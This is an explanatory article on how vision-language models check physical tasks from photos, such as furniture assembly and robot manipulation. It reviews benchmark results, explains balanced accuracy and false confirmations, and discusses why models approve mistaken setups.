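# How vision-language models misjudge the physical state of objects in task photos, and how these errors are measured

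## What must a model do to check a task from a photo?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. One use of these models is to check work that people have done with their hands. Suppose someone assembles a flat-pack bookcase with the left side panel back to front, so that its finished white edge faces the wall and its raw chipboard edge faces the room. If they send a model a photo of the bookcase taken from the front and ask "Did I do this right?", the correct answer is no.

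The picture is a task photo, which is an image of a physical task, in progress or just finished, that someone gives a model to check. The model has to determine the bookcase's physical state from the photo, including where each object is, which way it faces, what it is attached to, and whether it is open, closed, full or fastened. It also needs a reference that defines the correct setup. For the bookcase, that is the manual, which the builder has not sent.

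Procedural mistake detection means deciding from images or video whether someone carried out a step of a procedure correctly. In *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a short instruction and a single video frame, and outputs 0 for success or 1 for a mistake. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests a similar judgment about robots. Models receive the robot's instruction and a record of its attempt, and must decide whether the attempt succeeded.

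### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, so a photo must also be converted into vectors. A component called the vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of small square patches, often around 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's many layers then mix information between patches, so that the vector for a bit of white board also reflects what surrounds it. A small network called the projector converts the results into vectors the language model can use. The language model processes these together with the vectors for "Did I do this right?" and produces its answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

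The mistake may take up very little of the photo. If a bookcase two metres tall fills 1,000 pixels of height, an 18-millimetre panel edge is roughly nine pixels wide, less than one patch. The edge would cover more pixels if the builder stepped closer or the model accepted larger images, as many do. No step in this chain records "left panel, facing backwards" as a separate fact. If the information survives at all, it is spread over the numbers for a column of patches, and the language model has to use it in that form.

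### The steps of a check

Storks and colleagues describe the task as working out from the text what success would look like, then looking for evidence of it in the scene. This can be split further into five steps: find the relevant parts, read their state, recall or read the reference, compare the two, and give a verdict. A model doesn't have to do these in order or even separately; it can answer "Yes" straight away. But each step can go wrong in its own way, and the answer alone rarely shows which step failed.

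Storks and colleagues make the steps of a check visible by having the model question itself. The model writes a yes-or-no question about the procedure, answers it from the frame, and then judges whether the procedure step succeeded, repeating this for up to ten rounds. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 60% or less, the answer is recorded as "Unsure". The models tested are old (LLaVA 1.5, GPT-4o and others from that period), so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the transcripts are still useful examples of how a check can fail.

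To check a task from a photo, a model must find the parts. With the bookcase, it might miss the left panel's front edge or describe a back board that nobody has fitted yet. Storks and colleagues saw both kinds of error, when the model missed a trowel and when it described a bottle that wasn't there. Parts are also hard to refer to when a piece of furniture is symmetrical. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026), a set of questions about furniture-assembly videos, avoids verbal names such as "top railing" because they can be ambiguous and may lead a model to rely on what furniture usually looks like. It instead outlines and labels each part in an image, which someone photographing a half-built bookcase will not do.

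After the model finds the panel, it has to judge the panel's state. In the bookcase example, the panel is in the right place and the screws are in, but its orientation is wrong. A model that fails at this step correctly reports that a side panel is firmly attached on the left, but wrongly reports that its white edge faces the front. Attachment can be just as hard to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues mention a peg that stops just short of its hole, and a gripper that looks closed but never touches the object. A bookcase shelf that rests on its pegs without being locked to them would be a similar case.

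The model also needs a reference to compare the photo against. With no manual in the conversation, it must rely on general knowledge of bookcases. That might be enough here, since finished edges normally face the room, but it would not help with two near-identical shelves that differ by one drilled hole. If the builder does send the manual, the model has to interpret the drawings. *AssemState* (2026), a system from Tsinghua University, recovers from a manual which parts join into which larger pieces. It scored 62.80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented groupings, and got the entire structure exactly right 53.92% of the time, even though the parts came labelled and it received outlines of what belonged to each numbered step. If a model misreads which edge the manual puts in front, it can describe the photo perfectly and still approve the backwards panel.

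A model can read both the instructions and the photo well and still fail to compare them. A line drawing with arrows and floating screws looks very different from a photo of a living room. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, measured this difference inside four mid-sized models, using 113 pairs of an IKEA diagram and the video segment showing the same step. They compared how the encoder's vectors were arranged for the diagrams and for the video segments, on a scale from 0 (unrelated arrangements) to 1 (the same arrangement), and the result was close to 0. Their results also suggest that understanding the manual and comparing it with the scene are separate skills. Written descriptions of the diagrams raised models' scores on ordering manual steps by 23.6 percentage points, but adding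 such descriptions to the diagrams lowered scores on matching video to the right diagram by 3.1 points on average.

Finally, the model must determine whether its evidence is sufficient for a verdict. Storks and colleagues use the example of an instruction to put cut cherry tomatoes in a bowl. Checking whether there are tomatoes in the bowl is sensible, but a yes does not establish that the task is complete, because there may be more tomatoes on the counter. Similarly, confirming that a bookcase has a left side panel does not show which way the panel faces. Some checks are irrelevant to the task. For a task that involved tightening a screw, one model checked whether a person was wearing protective gear. A model can also contradict its own evidence. One correctly identified a mustard bottle on the countertop, then described it as being on the floor.

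The verdict also depends on a threshold. In Storks and colleagues' set-up, the model estimates the likelihood of a mistake, and the system reports one only if that likelihood passes a threshold, which the researchers tune on separate data. If the model gives the panel a 30% chance of being backwards, the system will report a possible mistake to the builder when the threshold is 25%, but will report that all is well when it is 50%.

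A model can also reach the right verdict after getting an earlier step wrong. Storks and colleagues found correct decisions that rested on irrelevant or uninformative evidence. If a model rejected the bookcase because it mistakenly judged a shelf to be missing, a test that scored only verdicts would count that as a success.

### Four ways to ask

"Did I do this right?" is a yes-or-no question, and guessing will be right half the time if the two answers are equally common. Liu and colleagues include such questions in their benchmark, IKEA-Bench, where a model sees part of an assembly video next to one diagram and judges whether they match. The wrong diagrams come from neighbouring steps, so the parts are the same and only their arrangement differs. For example, a leg may be next to the seat in one step and screwed on in the next. Navasardyan and colleagues concentrate on yes-or-no judgments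 because the explanations, failure categories and corrections that other researchers ask models for all depend on judging correctly whether the task succeeded.

A builder may prefer to ask the model to find the mistake. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built its Furniture Assembly Benchmark around this request, using partly assembled IKEA furniture. According to *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Έθνος, the researchers had first followed the AI's building instructions almost to the letter, often with chaotic results. A colleague later suggested asking the AI to spot errors. Models have improved quickly at this task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), a short gen-ai.news summary of another outlet's story, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored roughly 80%, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025.

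This form requires more than a yes or no, since the model must name the left panel and say what is wrong with it. But "Find the mistake" implies that there is one, so a model that finds the backwards panel with this prompt might still have approved the bookcase if asked whether it was right.

A model may be asked which step of the manual the builder has reached. IKEA-Bench tests this in two ways, giving the model either four diagrams to choose from or all the diagrams for the product. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a related test in which staff laid out and labelled the parts of a real piece of IKEA furniture, supplied the manual, and asked models in which step each part was first used. Top models scored around 40% in May 2026. For the bookcase, a model could correctly answer "step 6" without noticing which way the panel faces, because the builder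 is at step 6 either way.

The narrowest form is "Are these two parts connected?" *Flat-Pack Bench* has 87 multiple-choice questions of this type, asked about a video with the parts marked in a still image. People answered 97.7% of them correctly and GPT-5 answered 49.4%, while random guessing would get a third. This question also wouldn't reveal the mistake in the bookcase, because the backwards panel is connected to every shelf it should be and the correct answer is "yes".

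Scores from different forms of question therefore can't be compared directly. A score of 40% is well above chance with four options but below chance on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. More important for the builder, a model that can name the step or trace the connections may still not notice that a panel is the wrong way round.

### Right and wrong verdicts

The yes-or-no form has four possible outcomes. To sort answers into them, a benchmark needs ground truth, the answer it treats as correct for each photo.

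| | Model says the setup is correct | Model reports a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Setup is correct** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Setup contains a mistake** | False confirmation | Correct rejection |

A false confirmation is a verdict that a setup is correct when it contains a mistake, such as "Yes" to the bookcase with the backwards panel. A false alarm is a report of a mistake in a correct setup.

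Simply counting right answers mixes these outcomes together. Imagine 100 bookcase photos, of which 80 show correct bookcases and 20 show a backwards panel. A model that says "Yes" to everything gets 80% right and never catches a mistake. Balanced accuracy avoids this by working out the share of correct setups accepted and the share of wrong setups rejected, and averaging the two. For a model that accepts 72 of the 80 correct bookcases and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones:

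balanced accuracy = (72/80 + 8/20) / 2 = (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65

That model and the one that always says "Yes" both get 80 photos out of 100 right, but the latter has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve. Navasardyan and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because their robot recordings come from 14 sources with different proportions of failures, and a model could raise its plain accuracy by guessing the more common answer in each. Balanced accuracy can only be calculated when there are both successes and failures, so one source, which contains only failures, has no score of its own.

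The average gives both errors the same weight, but a builder would not. After a false alarm, the builder may only lose a few minutes checking the panel against the manual. But a builder who trusts the model may take apart a sound joint, and chipboard holds a screw less well the second time. After several false alarms, the builder may also ignore later warnings. Still, a false alarm usually gives the builder something specific to inspect.

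A false confirmation instead gives a builder who had a doubt a reason to stop looking. The builder keeps working until the back board won't slide in because the groove meant to hold it is at the front. By then there may be six more steps to undo. If the mistake is a loose wall bracket, it may go unnoticed until the bookcase tips. In robot learning, people may never look at the individual verdicts. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict can become a misleading reward, or leave a failed attempt among the examples a robot later learns from.

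Two models with the same balanced accuracy can be very different to use. A model that accepts 95% of correct bookcases and rejects 55% of wrong ones scores 0.75, as does a model that accepts 55% of correct bookcases and rejects 95% of wrong ones. The first misses 45% of wrong bookcases, while the second flags 45% of correct ones. Lowering the threshold for reporting a mistake makes the first model behave more like the second. Whether that is worth doing depends on how serious a missed mistake is compared with the inconvenience of a second look.

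## How well do models find assembly mistakes?

The best AI models can now find most of the mistakes in photos of half-built IKEA furniture. On Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark, the top score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. Scores on other assembly tests are much lower, but those tests mostly evaluated older or smaller models. They also measured narrower skills, such as telling whether two parts are connected or whether a diagram matches a scene.

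### Finding the mistake in a photo

Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI published the benchmark's results on 23 September 2026. The test uses 60 photos from three furniture builds, according to Epoch AI's *Aiden Ament* page. Pastor (2026) reports in *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* that, to make the photos, the researchers bought three pieces of IKEA furniture and began to assemble them, making occasional deliberate mistakes such as fitting a part backwards. They then showed the photos to different models along with the official manual.

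The models could also enlarge parts of the photo and run short Python programs. Enlarging matters because a mistake can be very small in the picture, like the edge of the backwards panel in the earlier bookcase example. Zooming in on that area can spread the edge over many patches, but it can't recover detail that the camera never captured.

The researchers sometimes kept building after a mistake, so it wasn't always in the latest step shown in the photo. This makes the test considerably harder. A model can check the latest step by finding it in the manual and comparing one diagram with the photo, but to catch an earlier mistake it may have to work out what the furniture should look like after all the steps so far. If the builder fitted the bookcase's side panel backwards at step 3 and has since reached step 6, the step 6 diagram may show the panel from an angle that hides the edge showing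 which way it faces, and the new shelves may cover some of the evidence in the photo.

According to Pastor, the best model was Claude 4.5 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Έθνος reports that no model got every photo right. GPT-6 Astra took an average of three minutes per photo, while earlier leading models took two to ten times as long. Three minutes is fine for someone who has stopped to check their work, but gen-ai.news notes that it is too slow for pointing out mistakes in live video from a phone camera.

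With only 60 photos, each one is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a difference of three or four points between two models would mean very little. If the photos were a random sample of possible mistakes, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 68% to 88% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80% (48 photos), and 18% to 41% for Claude 4.5, which scored 28% (about 17 photos). Luck is unlikely to explain an improvement that large. But the photos come from just three products, so they aren't independent, and a model that misunderstands one manual could fail on many photos of the same item. The results are good evidence that models have improved, but weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra would find 80% of mistakes in a wardrobe or a bed it had not been tested on.

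It is less clear how often GPT-6 Astra approves furniture that contains a mistake. Pastor writes that models had to decide whether the furniture was correctly assembled and, if it wasn't, find the error, which suggests that some photos show correct work. But DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written news item, says all 60 photos show deliberate mistakes. If that is right, the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Each of GPT-6 Astra's 12 failures would be either a false approval or a report of the wrong mistake, so its false approval rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

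If some of the photos show correct furniture, the rate of false confirmations could be higher. For example, if 20 builds were correct and 40 had mistakes, all 12 failures could be false confirmations, or 30% of the builds with mistakes. A model that approved every photo would then score 33%, more than the best model scored in November 2025. The best model would have had to reject at least three correct builds to score as low as it did. So if the set does contain many correct builds, false alarms partly explain the low scores of 2025.

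More than one company's models have improved. Epoch AI found that in September 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about seven months behind the best closed model. DoNews identifies the open-weight model as the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Epoch AI's 80% figure applies to a model with the right manual, suitable tools and several minutes to work. Someone checking their own bookcase may send only one photo, without the manual, through an app that doesn't let the model enlarge the image.

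### Following parts through a video

To find a mistake, a model often needs to know which parts are joined together. *Flat-Pack Bench*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests this with multiple-choice questions about videos of real furniture assembly. There are four kinds of question:

- **Ordering:** in what order did the assembly actions happen?
- **Temporal localization:** at what point in the assembly did a particular connection or state occur?
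- **Part mating:** which parts are connected to each other?
- **Tracking:** which part in one frame is the same object as a part in another?

The *Flat-Pack Bench* project page lists 103 temporal localization questions. The 87 questions about whether parts are connected are closer to what a builder needs. GPT-5 answered 49.4% of these correctly, missing 44, while people missed two.

GPT-5's score looks better than it is, because guessing would have got a third of the answers right. One simple way to adjust for this is to assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random:

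share known = (0.494 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.24

On that assumption, GPT-5 identified the connected parts without guessing in about a quarter of the questions, compared with about 97% for people. These figures are approximate because models can often rule out one option before guessing, but they show how far GPT-5 fell below people.

Across the whole benchmark, people answered more than 94% of questions correctly and the best systems only about 41%, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a summary of the study by the radio station 101.5 The Fox. The researchers tested about two dozen systems, and many barely did better than random guessing. GPT-5 was one of the systems tested, so its 49.4% on connections must have been above its own average, and the other kinds of question seem to have been even harder for it.

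A model can sometimes answer correctly without following the video. When the researchers first generated questions automatically, some could be answered from the labelled still image and common sense. In one, an incorrect option could be ruled out because it paired two parts that both looked like legs, which are unlikely to be joined to each other. In another, the wrong options looked very different from the right part, and the positions of the parts also revealed the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that question correctly, but it could have done so without the video. The researchers therefore selected the questions by hand to remove such shortcuts.

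They concluded that even with better questions, models made poor use of the information in the videos about what happened when. Models also had trouble keeping track of parts and recognising physical contact. This matters for finding mistakes because a model that relies on common sense about how furniture is normally built will tend to be right about a correctly assembled table, but will tend to misjudge a leg attached to the wrong rail as correctly placed.

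None of the benchmark's four kinds of questions cover whether the furniture is correctly assembled, so it doesn't measure how often a model would approve a mistake. The results show that GPT-5, released in August 2025, often lacked information it would have needed to reject one. Newer models may do much better, because most of the improvement on furniture photos came after GPT-5, which dates from about the time of Epoch AI's 28% score.

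### Matching a diagram to the real object

Epoch AI's test also required models to interpret the manual and compare its line drawings with a photo. IKEA-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests more directly how well models make this comparison. It has 1,623 questions about 29 IKEA products. The researchers used it to test 19 models with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are small enough for a university laboratory to run and inspect.

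The most relevant task in IKEA-Bench is judging whether a video segment matches a diagram. This is close to checking a task photo against a manual, but the mismatched diagrams show an earlier or later step. A mistake such as a backwards panel would be a different kind of mismatch, because it doesn't correspond to any page of the manual.

The drawings account for only part of the models' difficulty. Written descriptions helped the models put manual steps in order, so many of them could reason about steps that were described in words. But adding descriptions to the diagrams made the models slightly worse at matching. One possible reason is that a sentence such as "attach the leg to the seat" leaves out details that a drawing shows, including which way the leg faces and which hole the screw goes into. A model that relies on the sentence may then make less use of the drawing.

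The vision encoder may be another part of the problem. If it represented the assembly itself, steps whose diagrams had similar vectors should also have had video segments with similar vectors. Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two sets of similarities.

This suggests that the encoder contributes little to matching a drawing with a real object, and that most of the matching has to happen in the language model. The language model could still recognise a seat with three legs in both the drawing and the video, even if the encoder represented them in unrelated ways. The patterns may also have differed for reasons unconnected to assembly, since drawings vary in layout and number of arrows, and videos vary in lighting and the position of the builder's hands.

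GPT-6 Astra's result on Epoch AI's photos suggests that the difference between drawings and real scenes is not a fixed barrier, because finding a mistake in those photos generally required connecting the manual's drawings to real parts. It may have succeeded because it is a stronger model, because it could enlarge the photos and reason for three minutes, or because a still photo is easier to compare with a diagram than a video is. The two benchmarks differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't establish which ones mattered.

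### Why the scores don't share a scale

Similar scores on different tests can be misleading when placed side by side, because the tests may measure different things. In *LEGO Co-builder*, a 2025 study of AI assistants for LEGO assembly, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 40.54% on detecting the state of an assembly. The best systems scored 41% on *Flat-Pack Bench*, and top models reached 40% in May 2026 on Epoch AI's test of matching parts to manual steps, but these three scores measure different things.

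The LEGO result of 40.54% is an F1 score, which falls when a model misses real cases or flags false ones. The F1 score a model would get by guessing depends on how many cases in the test are positive. A model that labels everything positive scores 67% if half the cases are positive, but only 18% if a tenth are. So 40.54% could be poor or respectable, depending on the test. It is also the score of a 2024 model, so it isn't evidence of what models can do now.

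| | What the model receives | What it must answer | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture Assembly Benchmark | Photo, manual, enlarging tool and Python | What the mistake is | Leading closed and open-weight models, to September 2026 | Best score 80% |
| *Flat-Pack Bench*, connection questions | Video and a still image with labelled parts | Multiple choice | GPT-5 | 49.4%; people 97.7% |
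| IKEA-Bench, matching task | Video segment and diagram | Yes or no | 19 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters | Added text lowered scores by 3.1 points |
| *LEGO Co-builder*, state detection | LEGO assembly material | State of the assembly | GPT-4o, released in 2024 | F1 score of 40.54% |

The form of the answer changes what counts as a good score. A model is unlikely to name a mistake in a half-built chest of drawers by luck, since there are dozens of parts and several ways to get each one wrong. The 28% score on Epoch AI's benchmark therefore probably reflected some ability, although the same score on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

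Photos and videos are also hard for models in different ways. A video may show the moment when a screw goes in, which a later photo can't, but the model has to find that moment and follow the same part through many frames as hands pass in front of it. A photo requires no tracking but gives the model only one view. A low score on video questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same model would judge a clear photo.

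The choice of models makes an even larger difference. Scores on the same test, Epoch AI's photos, rose 52 percentage points in ten months, more than the 48-point gap between GPT-5 and people on the connection questions. A current model might do far better than GPT-5 on those questions, and small open models might do far worse than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's photos. Finding out would require running the same models on both sets.

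## Why do models confirm setups that are wrong?

Many models approve a setup by default when a photo leaves them unsure. Controlled experiments have tested three factors that can push a model toward approval: a general tendency to answer "yes", an expectation of what usually appears in a scene, and a mistaken description in the user's message. Those experiments used everyday photos, not photos of assembly or repairs, so it is an inference that these factors also lead models to approve errors such as a backwards bookcase panel.

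### How often models approve failed attempts

The most direct evidence comes from robots. *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, contains 2,197 manipulation attempts, of which 1,176 failed. Three quarters of the failures were unstaged. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the benchmark's sources. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so 0.77 should not be read as the limit for current models.

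Scores depended heavily on what a model needed to see. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.95 on a source where the failures were bad grasps and objects left in the wrong position or at the wrong angle. No model scored above 0.60 on contact-intensive assembly, and the average was 0.52. In these attempts, a person steered a robot arm to align, twist and push parts on a task board. The models saw the attempts from three cameras, including one on the robot's wrist. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked knowledge of this particular board, or that the parts were too small and the movements too precise. They conclude that models judge well when an object's visible movement reveals the outcome, but little better than chance when the outcome depends on physical contact.

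Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model more often approves wrongly or rejects wrongly, and Navasardyan and colleagues give separate rates for the two errors in only a few places. On 30 kitchen episodes that all ended in failure, Gemini 3 Flash approved 18, GPT-4o 14 and Gemma 8. Rates from so few episodes are unstable, and Gemini approved 13 in a second run.

RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, approved none of the 30. But on another source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes, so it was answering "failure" to almost everything.

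That habit makes it possible to estimate both error rates for the other models. RoboFAC-7B had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 over all the attempts pooled together. If it rejected practically every failure, it must also have rejected about 980 of the 1,021 successes. Its errors are therefore nearly all false alarms, and so is almost any error that another model shares with it. Navasardyan and colleagues report how far the errors of each pair of models overlap, as the number of shared errors divided by the number that either model made. For Gemini 3 Flash and RoboFAC-7B, the overlap is 0.11:

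false alarms / (980 + false confirmations) ≈ 0.11

Gemini's pooled balanced accuracy of 0.74 gives a second equation:

false alarms / 1,021 + false confirmations / 1,176 ≈ 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52

This works out to about 155 false alarms and 430 false confirmations, so Gemini rejected roughly 15% of the successes and approved 37% of the failures. The same calculation works for the other models, with an uncertainty of a few percentage points.

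| Model | Failures approved, 30 kitchen episodes | Failures approved, whole benchmark (estimate) | Successes rejected, whole benchmark (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 37% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 43% | 41% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 27% | 16% | 32% |

Gemini and Qwen lean toward approval. GPT-4o approves failures about as often as it rejects successes, and Gemma rejects successes twice as often as it approves failures. Gemini and Gemma have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Gemma would be much better at catching a backwards panel, and Gemini at confirming that a bookcase is correct.

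A model's bias toward approval can also grow when the recordings are unfamiliar. *Guardian* (2025) introduces a failure detector of the same name, which wrongly rejected 9% of successful attempts and approved 24% of failed ones on its developers' own test sets. In 61% of the failures it missed, the robot handled the right object and completed the movement, but left the object in the wrong state or place. By the estimate above, Guardian rejected a similar share of successes on *FailBench*, about 10%, but approved about two thirds of failures. The two test collections differ in many ways, but nearly all of the drop in accuracy seems to come from false confirmations.

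Newer detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar recordings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by one model of robot. On attempts from other laboratories and robots, it scored a random success higher than a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% before this training.

### What a model's reasoning shows

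Navasardyan and colleagues found the bias toward success by reading the reasoning Gemma generates before its answer. In the missed failures they describe, this reasoning often mentioned the problem, but Gemma passed the attempt anyway. For a failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning included the question of whether there was any reason to believe the attempt had failed, followed by the answer no. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, it included the question of whether the toy was inside or just at the opening, but no settled answer.

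Gemma also reported things the images did not show. In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's check described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, grapes seemed to be in the gripper in one camera view but were still on the table in two others, and Gemma relied on the first view. It also marked a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

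The researchers mainly read Gemma's reasoning, and they think it assumes success unless it finds proof of failure. But all the traces they describe come from missed failures, which always end in a verdict of success, so any doubt along the way will look as if Gemma resolved it in that direction. By the estimate above, Gemma raised considerably more false alarms than false confirmations, and the traces of those false alarms might show doubts resolved toward failure. Navasardyan and colleagues say that they followed no fixed protocol, inspected a small share of the errors and can make no statistical claim from them. The traces are good evidence of how a false confirmation comes about, but poor evidence that Gemma favors a verdict of success overall.

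Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so a lack of reasoning on hard cases doesn't explain the errors. More reasoning about the same attempt might still help, because difficult attempts would produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

### A lean toward "yes"

When a user asks "Did I do this right?", "yes" means approval, so a model that tends to say "yes" would confirm wrong setups whatever the photo showed. Researchers noticed this tendency in early vision-language models. In POPE, a test that Yifan Li and others published in 2023, models answer whether a named object is in a photo, and "yes" is correct exactly half the time. The three sets of absent objects are random objects, objects common across the whole photo collection, and objects that often appear with what the photo shows.

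In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small model from 2023, on all three POPE sets. It answered "yes" 50% of the time when the absent objects were random, 52% when they were common and 58% when they fitted the scene. So on POPE, the bias toward "yes" hardly appears unless the absent object is plausible.

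The bias toward "yes" is far stronger when the answer depends on a detail. Chan and colleagues also used six collections of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical prompts where the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. In one collection, Winoground, the two captions contain the same words in a different order, as "the drawer above the shelf" and "the shelf above the drawer" do. LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and was right 53% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 99% of the correct captions and 92% of the wrong ones. It judged both prompts in a pair correctly only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

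To look for a cause, Chan and colleagues altered the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input influences the next computation. In models like LLaVA, a large share of attention goes to the start of the input, which comes before the photo and the question and contains little information about either. In the last eight of LLaVA's 32 layers, they moved all of this attention to the photo and the question. "Yes" answers on Winoground fell from 95% to 75%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Removing the attention without reassigning it made almost no difference.

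Giving all of this attention to the question reduced errors more than giving it all to the photo, so a shortage of attention to the photo can't be the whole explanation. The change also lowered accuracy from 79% to 73% on MME, a collection where a broad impression of the photo is often enough. Chan and colleagues think that LLaVA relies by default on a coarse impression of its input and falls back on "yes" when the question needs more than that. The experiment isolates a cause inside LLaVA-1.5, but it is weak evidence about the large models people use in 2026.

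Models differ in how strongly they favour "yes", and some favour "no". *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on questions about objects in photos, with "yes" correct half the time. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 0% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 99% for Chameleon-7B. GPT-4o was close to even at 54%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" 31% of the time. Yet in *VaPR* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, another collection of minimal pairs. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then shifted the models in that study toward "no". The bias evidently depends on both the training and the questions, so a model's bias on furniture photos cannot be inferred from its results on POPE.

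A yes-or-no question also makes it hard to tell two biases apart. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of moral questions put to language models, distinguishes the verdict from the word that expresses it and from the position of that word among the options. The distinction matters for photo checks too, because one model may be biased towards the word "yes" and another towards approving people's work, however the question is phrased. Both will answer "yes" to "Did I do this right?" about the backwards panel. If the builder asks "Is there a mistake?", the first model will answer "yes" again, correctly this time, but it will give the same answer about a correct bookcase. The second will answer "no" and miss the panel again. Navasardyan and colleagues asked whether attempts had succeeded, so their results can't separate the two biases.

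### Expecting what usually belongs in a scene

LLaVA's extra "yes" answers about plausible objects on POPE suggest that context can also mislead models by counting for more than what is visible. Li and colleagues designed *ORIC* to test this. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to choose absent objects that would suit the photo, such as a sports ball on a baseball field where no ball is in view. To choose present objects, they gave GPT-4o only the names of the larger objects in the photo and picked smaller ones that it judged unlikely to be there. GPT-4o itself failed to recognise a train in a photo of an office.

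The models wrongly reported absent objects as present more often when the objects were plausible than when they were chosen at random, although the form of question was the same. GPT-4o wrongly reported 14% of the random objects and 28% of the plausible ones. The share rose from 11% to 33% for Janus-Pro-7B and from 2% to 18% for InternVL3-9B.

Context also led models to miss objects that were present. GPT-4o overlooked 14% of randomly chosen objects and 20% of unexpected ones. Size could explain part of this gap, since the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of those in each photo. But GPT-4o also recognised fewer of the large objects in *ORIC* (87%) than in POPE (95%), so size can't be the only reason. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

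This shows, under controlled conditions, that expectation changes whether models report an object as present. That it also changes what they report about an object's state is an inference. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this, using edited images that contradict what models know about familiar subjects. Its questions are worded neutrally so that they don't suggest the wrong answer, but they are mostly about counting and identifying things.

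If expectations affect judgments of physical state in the same way, they will usually lead the model to approve a setup, because most furniture in photos is correctly built. They would cause a false alarm only if a correct setup looked unusual, such as a shelf that the manual places at an odd height.

### When the user's message contains the mistake

A builder may not ask whether their setup is right. They might write, "I've fitted the left panel with the white edge facing the room. Which screws go in next?" A model can name the correct screws without checking the panel, and the builder will probably assume from the answer that the panel is fitted properly.

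*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correct false descriptions. The test has 1,080 images with ten questions each, 10,800 in total. For each image, the first three questions describe an object correctly and the other seven repeat the same false detail, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the 20 models tested corrected the false detail 56% of the time when it was the object's identity, 41% when it was a property such as colour, and 15% when it was the location. They objected to true descriptions only about 1% of the time, so the corrections were a response to the errors and not a habit of contradicting people.

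The figure for location is worrying for assembly, where so many mistakes consist of a part in the wrong place, but it depends a good deal on the examples. In a small follow-up with 30 images, three models and different false details, the models corrected 59% of wrong locations and 75% of wrong identities. Location still came last, but by a much smaller margin.

A model that doesn't correct the user may still have read the image correctly. For example, it can sensibly answer "Does the grey bicycle on the right have drop handlebars?" even if the bicycle isn't on the right. Ma and colleagues call such an answer cooperation and don't count it as an error, so the 85% of wrong locations that went uncorrected is not a rate of false confirmation. With the bookcase, however, cooperation leaves the mistake in place just as a false confirmation would.

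Differences between models suggest that these errors depend on how readily a model contradicts the user, as well as on perception. GPT-4o corrected 86% of wrong object identities, while the newer GPT-5 corrected 14%. GPT-5 is unlikely to be that much worse at telling a train from a bus.

Repeating a false detail seems to make models somewhat less likely to correct it. In half of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first false question and the seventh, and the largest fall was 16 points. The experiment doesn't isolate repetition as the cause, because the seventh false question also differs from the first and comes later in the conversation. No matching conversation introduced the false detail only at the end.

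Even wording with no false detail can change a model's verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each of 2,390 robot recordings about nine times, keeping the recording and the instruction's meaning the same. Models scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as failure and 4 and 5 as success. One model gave opposite scores to the same recording under "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

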